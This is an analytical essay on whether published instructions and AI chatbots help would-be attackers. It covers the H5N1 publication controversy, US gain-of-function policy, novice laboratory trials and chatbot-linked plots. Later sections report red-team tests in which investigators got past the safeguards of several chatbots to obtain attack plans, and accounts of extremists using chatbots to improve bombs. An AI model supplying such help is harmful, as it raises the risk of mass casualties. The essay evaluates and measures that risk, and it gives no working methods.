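Outsiders could not determine how lethal the virus was or how well it spread, because the original manuscript never became public. The answer mattered because instructions for making a mild virus that spreads badly are much less useful to an attacker than instructions for a lethal one that spreads well.

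### From redaction to publication

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, reviewed both manuscripts in autumn 2011. In December it recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could not enforce this. In an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), its members called the recommendation "unprecedented" for the life sciences.

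On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such experiments, but it lasted a year. In mid-February experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, and Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had funded the research, did not support full publication, according to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*. The participants knew the subject well, but many also had a stake in the outcome. They included the two lead researchers, interested journals, research funders and countries that had supplied the viruses, as Infection Control Today reported.

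The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some further scientific clarification.

The majority thought the revised paper was "not immediately enabling", because the viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority thought it was "immediately and directly enabling", because Fouchier's virus did spread that way and seemed as harmful as the natural strain. The 18 advisers had the full manuscript, a classified briefing and a chance to question the researchers, yet they could not agree on whether the paper would help an attacker. Other people's confident claims about published science therefore deserve some suspicion.

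The US health secretary accepted the board's advice in April. The Dutch government had insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his revised paper to an American journal, and he obtained one under protest. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 21 June.

### Misuse, preparedness and accident

The board originally argued for redaction because of how bad the worst outcome could be. Its members feared that the details could help "some person, organization, or government" make a similar virus, and that this might lead to a pandemic with a higher death rate than the one in 1918. Like Judge Warren's reasoning in the *Progressive* case, their argument did not require the catastrophe to be likely.

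Several people replied that H5N1 would make a poor weapon because an attacker cannot aim it at a particular population and doctors have vaccines and drugs against it. Keim answered that the world had too few doses and that a fast pandemic would spread before factories could make enough. He seems right about the damage, but he doesn't address motive, since most groups would have little use for a weapon that also kills their own supporters.

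Supporters of publication thought the papers would help health officials prepare. Kawaoka argued that the virus was already mutating in nature and that it would be "irresponsible" not to study how it might cause a pandemic. Officials who knew which genetic changes to look for might notice a dangerous strain earlier. Yong doubted that this would work yet, because monitoring was patchy in the poorer countries where H5N1 was most common, and manufacturers were unlikely to make more vaccine in response to a merely possible threat. The board's minority added that natural viruses might evolve differently, so focusing too much on the laboratory changes could distract officials from more important ones.

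H5N1 has since spread widely among wild mammals and, from 2024, American dairy cattle. Scientists who monitor it check new samples for mutations identified in ferret experiments, so the papers have been of some use. It is much harder to show that they led any government to act sooner or saved lives.

Redaction also created a diplomatic problem. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks send samples to foreign laboratories through a WHO network, and they had agreed on new rules for this in May 2011 after years of negotiation. If the United States then withheld results that might protect those countries, they could reasonably question whether to keep sending samples. The board's majority thought this could damage preparations for a pandemic.

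The experts in Geneva also concluded that redaction would not work in practice, because nobody could restrict the missing details to selected researchers when thousands of people might have had a legitimate reason to see them. Besides, as with the hydrogen bomb, the most valuable information may have been that success was possible, and Fouchier had already announced that at a conference.

The argument about accidents applies even without terrorists. SARS had already infected workers in high-security laboratories, and some scientists think the flu strain that reappeared in 1977, after about twenty years, escaped from a laboratory. *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies* (Butler and Ledford, 2012) reports that the board feared publishing the details would lead more laboratories to work on the modified viruses. Kawaoka's laboratory later had at least two safety incidents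 involving modified H5N1 viruses, in 2013 and 2019, though neither is known to have infected anyone.

A paper that no terrorist could follow might still increase the risk of an accident if it attracted dozens of competent scientists to the research. The attack record cannot show whether this happened, because it does not include accidents.

### What nobody asked the laboratory staff

Kathleen Vogel, who trained as a biochemist and then studied how scientists work, examined how American officials judged whether outsiders could repeat the experiments. She summarised her findings in *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* (Belfer Center, 2014). "Dual-use" research can be used for good or harm.

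She found that the judgement had rested almost entirely on explicit knowledge. The board studied the manuscripts and spoke to Fouchier and Kawaoka, but its members did not visit either laboratory or interview at length the people who had done the work over several years, so they could not tell how much the work depended on skills the papers left out. A senior scientist may not know this either, since students and technicians often do most of the practical work.

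Intelligence analysts might have filled the gap, but Vogel found that the key analytic units had no access to the manuscripts or the board's discussions and became involved only after the board's first recommendation. The board knew a lot about virology and the analysts were supposed to know about terrorists, but the two groups worked largely apart. Some analysts also distrusted the board because they suspected conflicts of interest.

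Vogel wants analysts to question whole research teams about how they did the work, and to consult social scientists who study how skills spread. This would have been clearly better than reading a manuscript and checking whether it included every step. It might have shown that the board's first recommendation exaggerated the danger, but her summary does not establish that. She shows that officials failed to measure the tacit knowledge involved, but not that the experiments required a lot of it.

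Interviews also have limits. The Rotterdam staff could have described how difficult the first success was, but they might have misjudged how difficult the second would be, because a team that makes a discovery spends much of its time on failed attempts that later teams can skip once they know what worked. The best evidence would come from asking another laboratory to repeat the work, which would create one more place from which the virus could escape.

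### What an expert can get from a paper

Other flu specialists soon built on the published results. In 2013, teams in London and Beijing each published detailed analyses of a protein from one of the modified viruses, and a team in Harbin, China, reported bird-flu hybrids that spread between guinea pigs. None of these studies exactly repeated the earlier work, and the Harbin team may have begun before the papers appeared. But they show that a few pages of text can be very useful to people who already have the equipment, the training and colleagues to ask.

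Scientific papers are written for specialists and leave out what every specialist knows. A flu virologist who reads that a method worked learns which of many possible approaches is worth following and already has most of the tacit knowledge needed to follow it. A novice would struggle even to recognise what was missing. So when an expert laboratory repeats an experiment from a paper, this is good evidence that experts can learn from papers, but almost no evidence that a novice could.

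The H5N1 papers could have helped a trained virologist considerably, but they would have given almost no help to a poorly trained group such as Aum's biologists. People on both sides of the debate tend to overlook this difference. Some treat a successful replication as proof that terrorists could follow the same text, while others treat the failures of groups like Aum as proof that publication is safe.

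Trained people can also carry out attacks. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory. Ivins died before any trial, and some scientists still dispute the FBI's case. If the FBI was right, the deadliest biological attack in modern American history came from an expert with legitimate access to the material. He would not have needed a published recipe, but a different expert might learn something from one.

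Experts are not especially rare, either. Righetti's model, described earlier, assumes that about 89,000 people can already make a virus as complex as influenza. Almost none of them wants to start a pandemic, and most know little about the specific experiments in the H5N1 papers. The papers matter most if one of the few who do want to start a pandemic reads them. Laboratory trials are needed to test whether AI systems can now give non-experts some of what a paper leaves out.

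### The 1918 flu, horsepox and other disputes

The argument over H5N1 was one of several about published biology. No known attack has used any of the work in this table.

| Year | Published work | Main worry | What happened to the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Artificial synthesis of poliovirus | Others could make viruses without having a sample | Published |
| 2005 | Reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus | A virus that had killed tens of millions existed again | Published after NSABB approved |
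| 2012 | H5N1 that spreads between ferrets | An attacker could start a pandemic | Published after revision |
| 2013 | A new strain of the botulism bacterium | Its toxin appeared to have no antidote | The researchers withheld the genetic sequence |
| 2018 | Synthesis of horsepox virus | Similar work could bring back smallpox | Published |

The NSABB unanimously approved the 2005 papers on the 1918 virus, even though that virus had caused one of the worst pandemics in history. Its different response in 2011 is understandable, because by 2005 most people had some immunity to flu viruses related to the 1918 strain, while hardly anyone had ever caught H5N1. In 2004, critics had already attacked the laboratory safety precautions in Kawaoka's own experiments with an engineered 1918 virus, as *1918 Flu Experiments Spark Concerns About Biosafety* reported.

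David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta in Canada synthesised horsepox as part of work on a smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is not known to be a serious danger to people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which vaccination campaigns had wiped out by 1980, and critics complained that the paper made smallpox easier to recreate. WHO's smallpox advisers recorded that the work had not taken exceptional skill, money or time. But they were specialists judging a laboratory that had studied this family of viruses for decades, so their judgement is weak evidence of how a beginner would do.

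The 2013 case is the only one in which the researchers withheld the key information, because no antidote seemed to work. Later tests found that an existing antidote worked, and the sequence became public. A temporary delay was therefore possible when a small team controlled the data and had a clear reason to wait. The delay had relatively few drawbacks, but it isn't known to have stopped anyone.

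Someone with the right skills can use a published genetic sequence to make certain viruses without getting a sample, whereas no document can provide a terrorist with the uranium for a nuclear weapon. In biology, explicit knowledge can therefore lower the materials barrier as well as the knowledge barrier. The remaining protection comes from the skill required and from companies that refuse suspicious orders for DNA.

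### Fourteen years without an attack

Nobody is known to have used the H5N1 papers in an attack, or to have tried. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, because if thousands of angry people could have used the papers to start a pandemic, at least one of them probably would have by now.

The absence of an attack since 2012 is weak evidence about all but the most extreme claims about how much the papers helped attackers, because so few people could have used them. An attacker would have needed to want an uncontrollable epidemic and to have a suitable virus, a well-equipped laboratory and years of training. Suppose, as an invented example, that five groups since 2012 have wanted to cause a pandemic, and that each had a one in 100 chance of having everything else it needed. Even if the papers guaranteed success to any group that did, the chance of seeing no attack would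 still be about 95 percent. If the papers were useless, it would be 100 percent, so fourteen years without an attack is little help in telling the two cases apart.

The ricin record is more informative than the H5N1 record because people tried to make ricin and left evidence of where they got stuck, whereas there are no known attempts with H5N1. Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo both worked on anthrax, which does not spread from person to person, and neither had anyone who could have repeated Fouchier's work.

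A government could also have used the papers without attacking anyone. The Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme for nearly two decades after signing a treaty banning such weapons. If a state programme today had learned something from the papers, the public would probably not know.

Publication probably did not remove the last barrier for any group that was otherwise ready to attack. Lacking intent, skill or a laboratory was enough to stop nearly all would-be attackers. The record cannot show how useful the papers would be to a group that had all three.

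### US policy in 2026

American officials have gradually shifted their attention from the publication of such research to the research itself. The NSABB recommended this in 2012 because a dangerous result is much harder to contain once a team has obtained it and written it up. The government introduced new rules that March and later replaced or added to them several times. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a stricter policy.

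The current policy, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society (United States Government, 2026). The seven include making an agent spread more easily and changing which species it can infect, so a proposal to repeat either 2012 experiment would almost certainly be ineligible. The list also covers bringing back extinct agents, so the same is true of a proposal to recreate the 1918 virus.

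Projects that only might have such results can still get funding if an independent review body finds that they fall outside the ban. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy does not ban purely computational work, such as designing a virus on a computer, unless it involves certain foreign countries, institutions or people.

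The policy is much less strict about publication. It suggests that journals consider extra review for papers on potentially dangerous work, and tells research institutions to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, states that the policy does not aim to stop researchers from publishing basic or applied research.

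Scientists disagree about whether the ban is a good idea, and some who want tighter controls dislike its wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules, thinks officials could apply the ban in ways that range from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

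Much depends on the detailed guidance from each funding agency. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue it and another gives them 180, so the deadline would be mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. The projects NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous remain paused until it has its own rules in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

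The ban also covers only federal money, so it would not have stopped the horsepox project, which a private company funded at a Canadian university. A group of officials is due to consider rules for private funding.

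## AI chatbots as a new source of instructions

Unlike a printed manual, an AI chatbot can answer follow-up questions, adjust an explanation to what the user already understands and suggest why a procedure has gone wrong. Kamel Bourgass copied out a ricin recipe and had no way of finding out that it hardly worked. Najibullah Zazi got stuck while making his bomb and emailed a contact for help, which led to his arrest. People disagree about whether chatbots offer a new kind of help or only a quicker way of reading the old manuals.

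A chatbot is arguably just one more manual. Developers train chatbots largely on public text, so most of what appears in their answers is available elsewhere. The answers also contain errors, and a beginner who cannot spot a mistake in a pamphlet will not spot one in a chatbot's answer. The user still has to buy the materials, do the work and avoid arrest.

The opposite view is that a chatbot works more like a teacher. In *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, Alexe (2026) describes biosecurity experts who tested public chatbots and got very detailed suggestions about acquiring and using pathogens. Alexe worries that such tools lower long-standing barriers. If attackers need practised skill as well as instructions, as Kenney argued, it matters a great deal whether a chatbot can teach any of that skill.

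A chatbot can probably convey some tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge includes manual skill, such as the steadiness needed to transfer a tiny drop of liquid, which a chatbot can do little to teach. It also includes know-how that specialists could easily put into words but have never bothered to publish, such as the three most likely reasons a batch of cells has died. A chatbot may be very good at supplying this second kind. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

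A chatbot also changes the trade-off between help and secrecy. It offers some of a teacher's help without involving another person, who might be an informant like the one in Ohio. It is less private than a book, because the company that runs it can read conversations, suspend accounts and call the police. But no company monitors the conversations when someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

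### Eight weeks in a laboratory

For a chatbot, answering exam questions about laboratory work is very different from helping a beginner do it. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public test of such help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting harmless tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. LLM stands for large language model, the technology behind chatbots. Luca Righetti, who built the bioterrorism model described earlier, was one of the paper's two senior authors.

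The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and 39 four-hour sessions. Nobody taught them the procedures or told them which supplies to use. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so refusals cannot explain the results.

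The main measure was whether a participant finished all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 percent), as did five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this good for the AI group about three times in four.

With only nine people finishing, the trial could not say much about the size of any effect on the whole sequence. The results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter of what it would have been, or multiplying it by 2.6. The smaller measures are more informative, and they mostly favour AI:

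- The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks. (The other two tasks were basic liquid handling and a measurement at the end.)
- In cell growing, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. They also got there about six days sooner.
- Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. More of the AI group completed 21 of them.

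They pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

The exception among the 22 steps was the last step of DNA assembly. The models gave participants good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but DNA assembly required the models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend specific supplies, and they often got these wrong. The AI group ordered materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to order the right ones. This seems to fit the hardest-step model better than the multiplying one, because help with growing cells, which most people managed anyway, did little for those who then got stuck on DNA assembly.

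Both groups of participants rated YouTube the most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

### What the trial shows about free information

Before the trial, researchers collected predictions from biology specialists and from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. METR reports that the small effect surprised most people in both groups and that several lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. The forecasters had seen models beat experts on written tests and expected more of that ability to carry over to laboratory work.

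The internet group is at least as informative as the AI group, because it tested the argument from free information almost directly. These participants had the open web, a laboratory with the right supplies somewhere on its shelves, and no police to worry about. The trial had removed the materials barrier and nearly all of the execution barrier, and more than nine in ten of them still failed. Lack of knowledge was plainly a binding barrier for these beginners, even though they could find the explicit part online. No historical case shows this so clearly, because real attackers nearly always faced several barriers at once.

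However, five of the 76 beginners finished the core tasks in at most 156 hours, with no teacher and no AI. The participants were not a random sample of the public, since most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. They worked with a harmless virus, and a dangerous one could present other difficulties. But a small minority of motivated students can evidently pick up the tacit knowledge involved on their own if they are given a laboratory.

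It is hard to say whether a real attacker would do better or worse than the trial's participants. A terrorist could work for years and might learn to use the models much more skilfully than the participants did, 40 percent of whom never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. But a terrorist would also have to find a laboratory and hide the work. METR's account of the trial leaves open whether such experiments overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

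### Other trials and newer models

The Active Site trial is good evidence about mid-2025, but the models it tested are now obsolete, so it is a poor guide to what the same participants could do today. Developers released four new frontier models during the eight-week experiment, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable.

By mid-2026 researchers had published at least eleven trials comparing how people did on biology tasks with and without AI. In most, including those by RAND, OpenAI, Anthropic and a team led by Zhang and Knight, people wrote plans or answered questions. Few trials took place in a laboratory, and all of those except Active Site's were small or short. In one, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten beginners tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin.

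| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 36 people, from novices to experts | Planning a biological attack | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | Written questions about creating a biological threat | Small gains, not significant, larger for the biologists |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | 10 novices | Laboratory work with bacteria | Some improvement, not significant |
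| Active Site, 2025 | 153 novices | Laboratory work resembling virus construction | 5.2 percent finished, against 6.6 percent without AI |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026 | Novices | Eight sets of biology questions | About four times as accurate |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 biologists with doctorates | Written plans for a catastrophic biological scenario | Average score of 0.64, against 0.37 without AI |

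The effects measured in paper exercises grew from almost nothing in 2024 to large in 2026, most likely because the models improved, although the tasks also differed. Even in Anthropic's trial, the only one in the table that used a 2026 model (Claude Mythos Preview), graders did not judge the best plans fully workable.

In Zhang and Knight's trial, novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that had expert scores. But the novices scored lower than the AI models did alone, presumably because they asked the wrong questions or overruled correct answers. If that also happened in the laboratory, beginners might gain a lot by getting better at using AI, even if the models did not improve.

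As of mid-2026, nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of trained biologists using chatbots. This is a serious gap, because specialists can recognise a bad answer and already have the manual skills that a chatbot cannot supply, so AI may be most useful to experts, as the H5N1 papers were.

Laboratory trials will probably keep lagging behind the models. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR's account proposes running a trial about every six months. Later results should be easier to interpret because there is now a baseline for what beginners can do without AI.

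### Plots that involved a chatbot

People have started using chatbots to plan real attacks. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a think tank in The Hague, reports at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, and then analyses twelve. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) summarises research by Clara Broekaert and Lucas Webber, who found that such plots increased significantly during 2025 and that some plotters used AI for interactive, step-by-step guidance.

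Investigators were almost certain to find more chatbot conversations on plotters' phones in 2025 than in 2023, even if the conversations had helped nobody, because ordinary people also used chatbots far more. Similarly, finding a copy of the Cookbook on a bomber's shelf did not establish that the book had contributed to the attack.

In the best-known American cases, the attackers had other sources of help. Matthew Livelsberger, who blew up a rented truck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025, had asked ChatGPT about explosives, according to the police, but he was also a serving Special Forces soldier. In May 2025, Guy Bartkus died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Federal prosecutors said he had researched explosives with an AI chat program, but they also charged another man with sending him materials and said the two had experimented together. Both men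 used AI, and it may have saved them some time, but neither looks like someone who would have been helpless without it.

Authorities say that gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). AI seems even less necessary in these cases, because shooting people takes little technical knowledge, as the attack on Utøya showed. In August 2026, Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack, and alleged only that he had used AI in the "potential planning".

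Some plotters use chatbots for something other than instructions. Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend. He did not need a chatbot to learn what a crossbow does, so if the chatbot contributed, it did so by encouraging him. Such encouragement would increase the number of people who intend to attack without lowering the knowledge barrier.

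Chatbots may eventually provide much better evidence than books did about whether instructions contributed to an attack. From a saved conversation, investigators can see what the user asked, in what order, and often what had just gone wrong. If a plotter described a failure, received a correction and then built a working device that incorporated it, investigators could make a strong case that the answer helped. None of the cases above has produced public evidence of this kind.

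### The Delhi explosion

The deadliest attack linked to a chatbot is the car explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi on 10 November 2025, which killed more than a dozen people. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors extremists online, found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the attack.

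Researching a bomb is much easier than building one, and the cell had other help. Several of the suspects were doctors, and the Indian press reported in the weeks after the explosion that a handler abroad had sent one of them bomb-making videos. As in the Cologne ricin case, it is unclear which source of help was decisive.

AI may well have assisted the attack in the sense that someone in the cell asked a chatbot about explosives. No public evidence shows that the bomb would have failed or been weaker without the chatbot. To establish that, investigators would have to match particular answers to features of the device, or show that the cell was stuck until it consulted the chatbot.

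### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed evidence comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarizes her report at length. Former members of both main factions, one of them aligned with Islamic State, described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots to fix weapons, identify captured equipment, improve explosive devices, plan attacks and, afterwards, review what had gone wrong.

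Foreign jihadists came to the camps with laptops between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders. One session reportedly had 30 to 50 participants. Both factions set up specialist units that put questions to the chatbots and passed the answers to commanders. Ordinary fighters generally had no access to the chatbots.

If the accounts are accurate, some of this use changed the group's weapons and tactics. One man said that the group's bombs became more powerful after it followed a chatbot's advice. Another described losing 60 of 200 fighters in an attack, then learning with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. A third told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you" and that AI provided accuracy, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). People without a teacher acquire tacit knowledge mainly through trial and error,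 and he was claiming that a chatbot had let the group skip some of that process.

There are good reasons for caution. The former members were recalling events that outsiders could not check. Foreign jihadists were visiting the camps at the same time and could have improved the bombs. A group that has been at war for over a decade also learns from experience. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that any attack would have been impossible without it.

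The interview dates are also uncertain. Small Wars Journal places most of the interviews in 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner places them in 2025 and 2026. The later dates fit better with accounts of training that continued into 2025. Either way, much of the experience the former members described was with models that are now badly out of date.

Boko Haram probably did not need AI to fight, but may have needed it for some of the improvements. Because the group already had explosives, territory, fighters and people willing to die, even modest advice could make its attacks worse. A lone beginner in a European city has almost none of these advantages, so the interviews are weak evidence about what chatbots do for lone attackers.

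The commanders also needed human teachers to get useful results from AI. They learned to use chatbots well through the same jihadist networks that had long spread weapons skills. Intelligence services therefore have people to watch, at least while the skill remains scarce.

### The case that little has changed

Some terrorism scholars think people are exaggerating the threat from AI. They accept that it speeds up propaganda and research on targets, but they see little evidence that it lets terrorists do anything they could not do before. Terrorists have historically been quick to adopt new ways of communicating, from newspapers to live video, but conservative about weapons. Earlier alarms also give reason for doubt. President Obama warned in 2009 that terrorists might attack through computers, but nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.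 Money that governments spend on a hypothetical danger is also unavailable for preventing knife and vehicle attacks.

European figures are compatible with this view. Cook (2026), in *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*, reports that terrorists carried out or attempted 45 attacks in the European Union in 2025. About half failed or were stopped by the authorities. Six people died, and none of the attacks caused mass casualties. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found a threat that was "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed".

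But these figures could not reveal a moderate effect. Suppose AI helped with ten of the 45 attacks and raised the chance of success in each from 50 to 60 percent. That would add, on average, one successful attack, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary variation between years. Most of the official reports also date from 2025, so they cover a period when the models were weaker and fewer people knew how to use them.

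The sceptical argument also became harder to defend during 2026. When scholars set it out in May, they could cite Thomas Hegghammer, a leading historian of jihadism, who had observed that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI, because they had no operational need for it. That summer, Juelich reported that two jihadist factions were using it routinely.

The sceptics are right that nobody has shown a chatbot giving terrorists an entirely new kind of weapon, but their distinction between greater efficiency and new capability is less useful than it sounds. A task that takes a beginner two years without help and two months with it was always possible, but with help many more people will finish it before they lose interest, run out of money or attract the attention of the police. Danzig and colleagues concluded from Aum Shinrikyo that terrorists need time, so saving them time is uplift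 even if every fact involved was already in a library.

### The US government's test

In April 2026 investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked what the public versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would provide. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in November, reports that all four produced feasible attack plans. Two of the plans involved homemade bombs and two involved attacks on the electricity grid. Each took less than 12 hours.

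All four companies' safeguards reacted, for instance by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but the investigators got around them with well-known techniques. The companies told GAO that they had since strengthened their protections. Other tests have also found safeguards unreliable. Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 requests to 27 models and judged that 32 percent of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information, DW reported.

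GAO acknowledged that the information "wasn't new", but its investigators were impressed that the chatbots combined it into a plan within hours. They would have expected that to take weeks or months. Powell also combined existing information for readers of the Cookbook, but a chatbot can do it for one person's particular plan. The time saving is plausible, but the test does not measure it well. The investigators ran each platform once, according to ABC News. A skilled auditor might also have assembled a decent plan fairly quickly with a search engine.

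The investigators checked accuracy more carefully than most testers do. They visited or watched locations, did their own research and consulted the commander of a big-city bomb squad, so the plans were probably not nonsense. But an expert's opinion that a plan could work doesn't show that a beginner could carry it out. The investigators did not buy the materials, build a bomb or hide one from neighbours. The Glasgow and Times Square bombers and the Barcelona cell also had plans, but their bombings failed.

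How much work remains after planning an attack depends on the weapon. Little remains for a rifle attack in a country where rifles are easy to buy, so the plan adds little that the attacker lacked. Much more remains for a large bomb, and the most for an engineered virus, where even people with a laboratory and AI mostly failed in 2025. A chatbot could help most partway through this work, when a bomb-maker runs into a problem. GAO tested the planning stage, but no public experiment has tested this later stage for explosives.

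At least one attempt is known to have failed at that later stage. According to ABC News, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with the help of its model. This single failure does not show how much the model helped them or how close they came to succeeding.

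## What the cases share, where they differ, and what silence proves

The table covers the same four questions for every case, and its last column shows the barrier that seems to have been binding. Some of these entries are judgement calls.

| Case | Correct and complete? | How many wanted to use it? | What happened to those who tried? | What else stood in their way? | Barrier that seems to have bound |
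|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American bomb manuals | Mostly correct, with dangerous errors | Very few of millions of readers | Some bombings, injuries and arrests | Police, risk of injury | Tacit knowledge, execution |
| Hydrogen-bomb article, states | Correct outline without engineering detail | A few governments | India and North Korea claimed the weapon decades later | Fission bombs, testing, politics | Materials, tacit knowledge |
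| Nuclear information, small groups | Probably incomplete | A few, including al-Qaeda | None is known to have got enough material | Guards and safeguards | Materials |
| Online jihadist manuals | Mixed, improving | Many plotters | Boston succeeded, many others failed | Police, informants | Tacit knowledge |
| Copeland and Breivik | Usable, though Breivik had to adapt it | Two men, known because they succeeded | Their bombs killed 11 people | Restricted materials, for Breivik | None stopped them |
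| Homemade guns | Usable, often unreliable | Few, where better guns were available | Killings in Germany and Japan, many early arrests | Police | Execution |
| Ricin recipes | Often poor, later better | Dozens of plotters | Some made ricin, none caused mass casualties | Early arrest | Execution, tacit knowledge |
| Aum's nerve agents | Correct | One rich sect | More than 20 deaths | A factory accident, fear of a raid | Tacit knowledge, execution |
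| Aum's biological weapons | Good | The same sect | Every attack failed | A harmless strain, bad management | Tacit knowledge, materials |
| H5N1 papers | Usable by experts | Nobody known | No known attempts | Need for a laboratory and training | Unknown |
| AI chatbots, to late 2026 | Mixed, improving fast | A dozen or so Western plots, and Boko Haram | Some attacks, with causal use unproven | Varied, and many had other help | Too early to tell |

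The main barrier in the table varies by weapon. Small groups could not get the material for a nuclear weapon, whatever they read. Bomb-makers could usually get materials, but many lacked the skill to use them. Ricin makers had a poison that is hard to spread. Americans who wanted a gun could usually buy a better one than they could build.

A looser pattern is that attackers seem to do better with weapons whose faults are quickly apparent. When a gun doesn't fire, its builder knows at once that something is wrong, and Yamagami spent months building and testing his. A tank of harmless bacteria looks much like a tank of dangerous ones. Aum's leaders could tell the difference by using mice, and they carried on anyway. Guns are also simpler than germs, so this can't be the whole explanation, but it suggests that a source of help could be valuable just for identifying what went wrong.

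The table is least informative about engineered viruses, which are among the most dangerous weapons in it.

### Four explanations of a quiet record

At least four explanations could account for how rarely published instructions have led to serious attacks:

1. Knowledge did not bind, because people who wanted to attack already knew enough or could easily find out.
2. Knowledge did bind, but text did not carry the part that people lacked.
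3. Hardly anyone tried.
4. Another barrier stopped people first.

They have very different implications for a source of help better than text, such as a patient teacher or a very capable chatbot.

The claim that lack of knowledge did not hold attackers back fits truck attacks, stabbings and most shootings, which require the attacker to learn very little. It also fits some poisonings. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes databases of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots that START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, compiles from public sources. In these databases, twelve individuals each killed at least five people, 203 in total. Only one is known to have had an advanced education, and all twelve had criminal rather than ideological motives. If such cases are typical, better help for attackers would change little. But if would-be attackers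 already knew enough, something else must have kept attacks rare.

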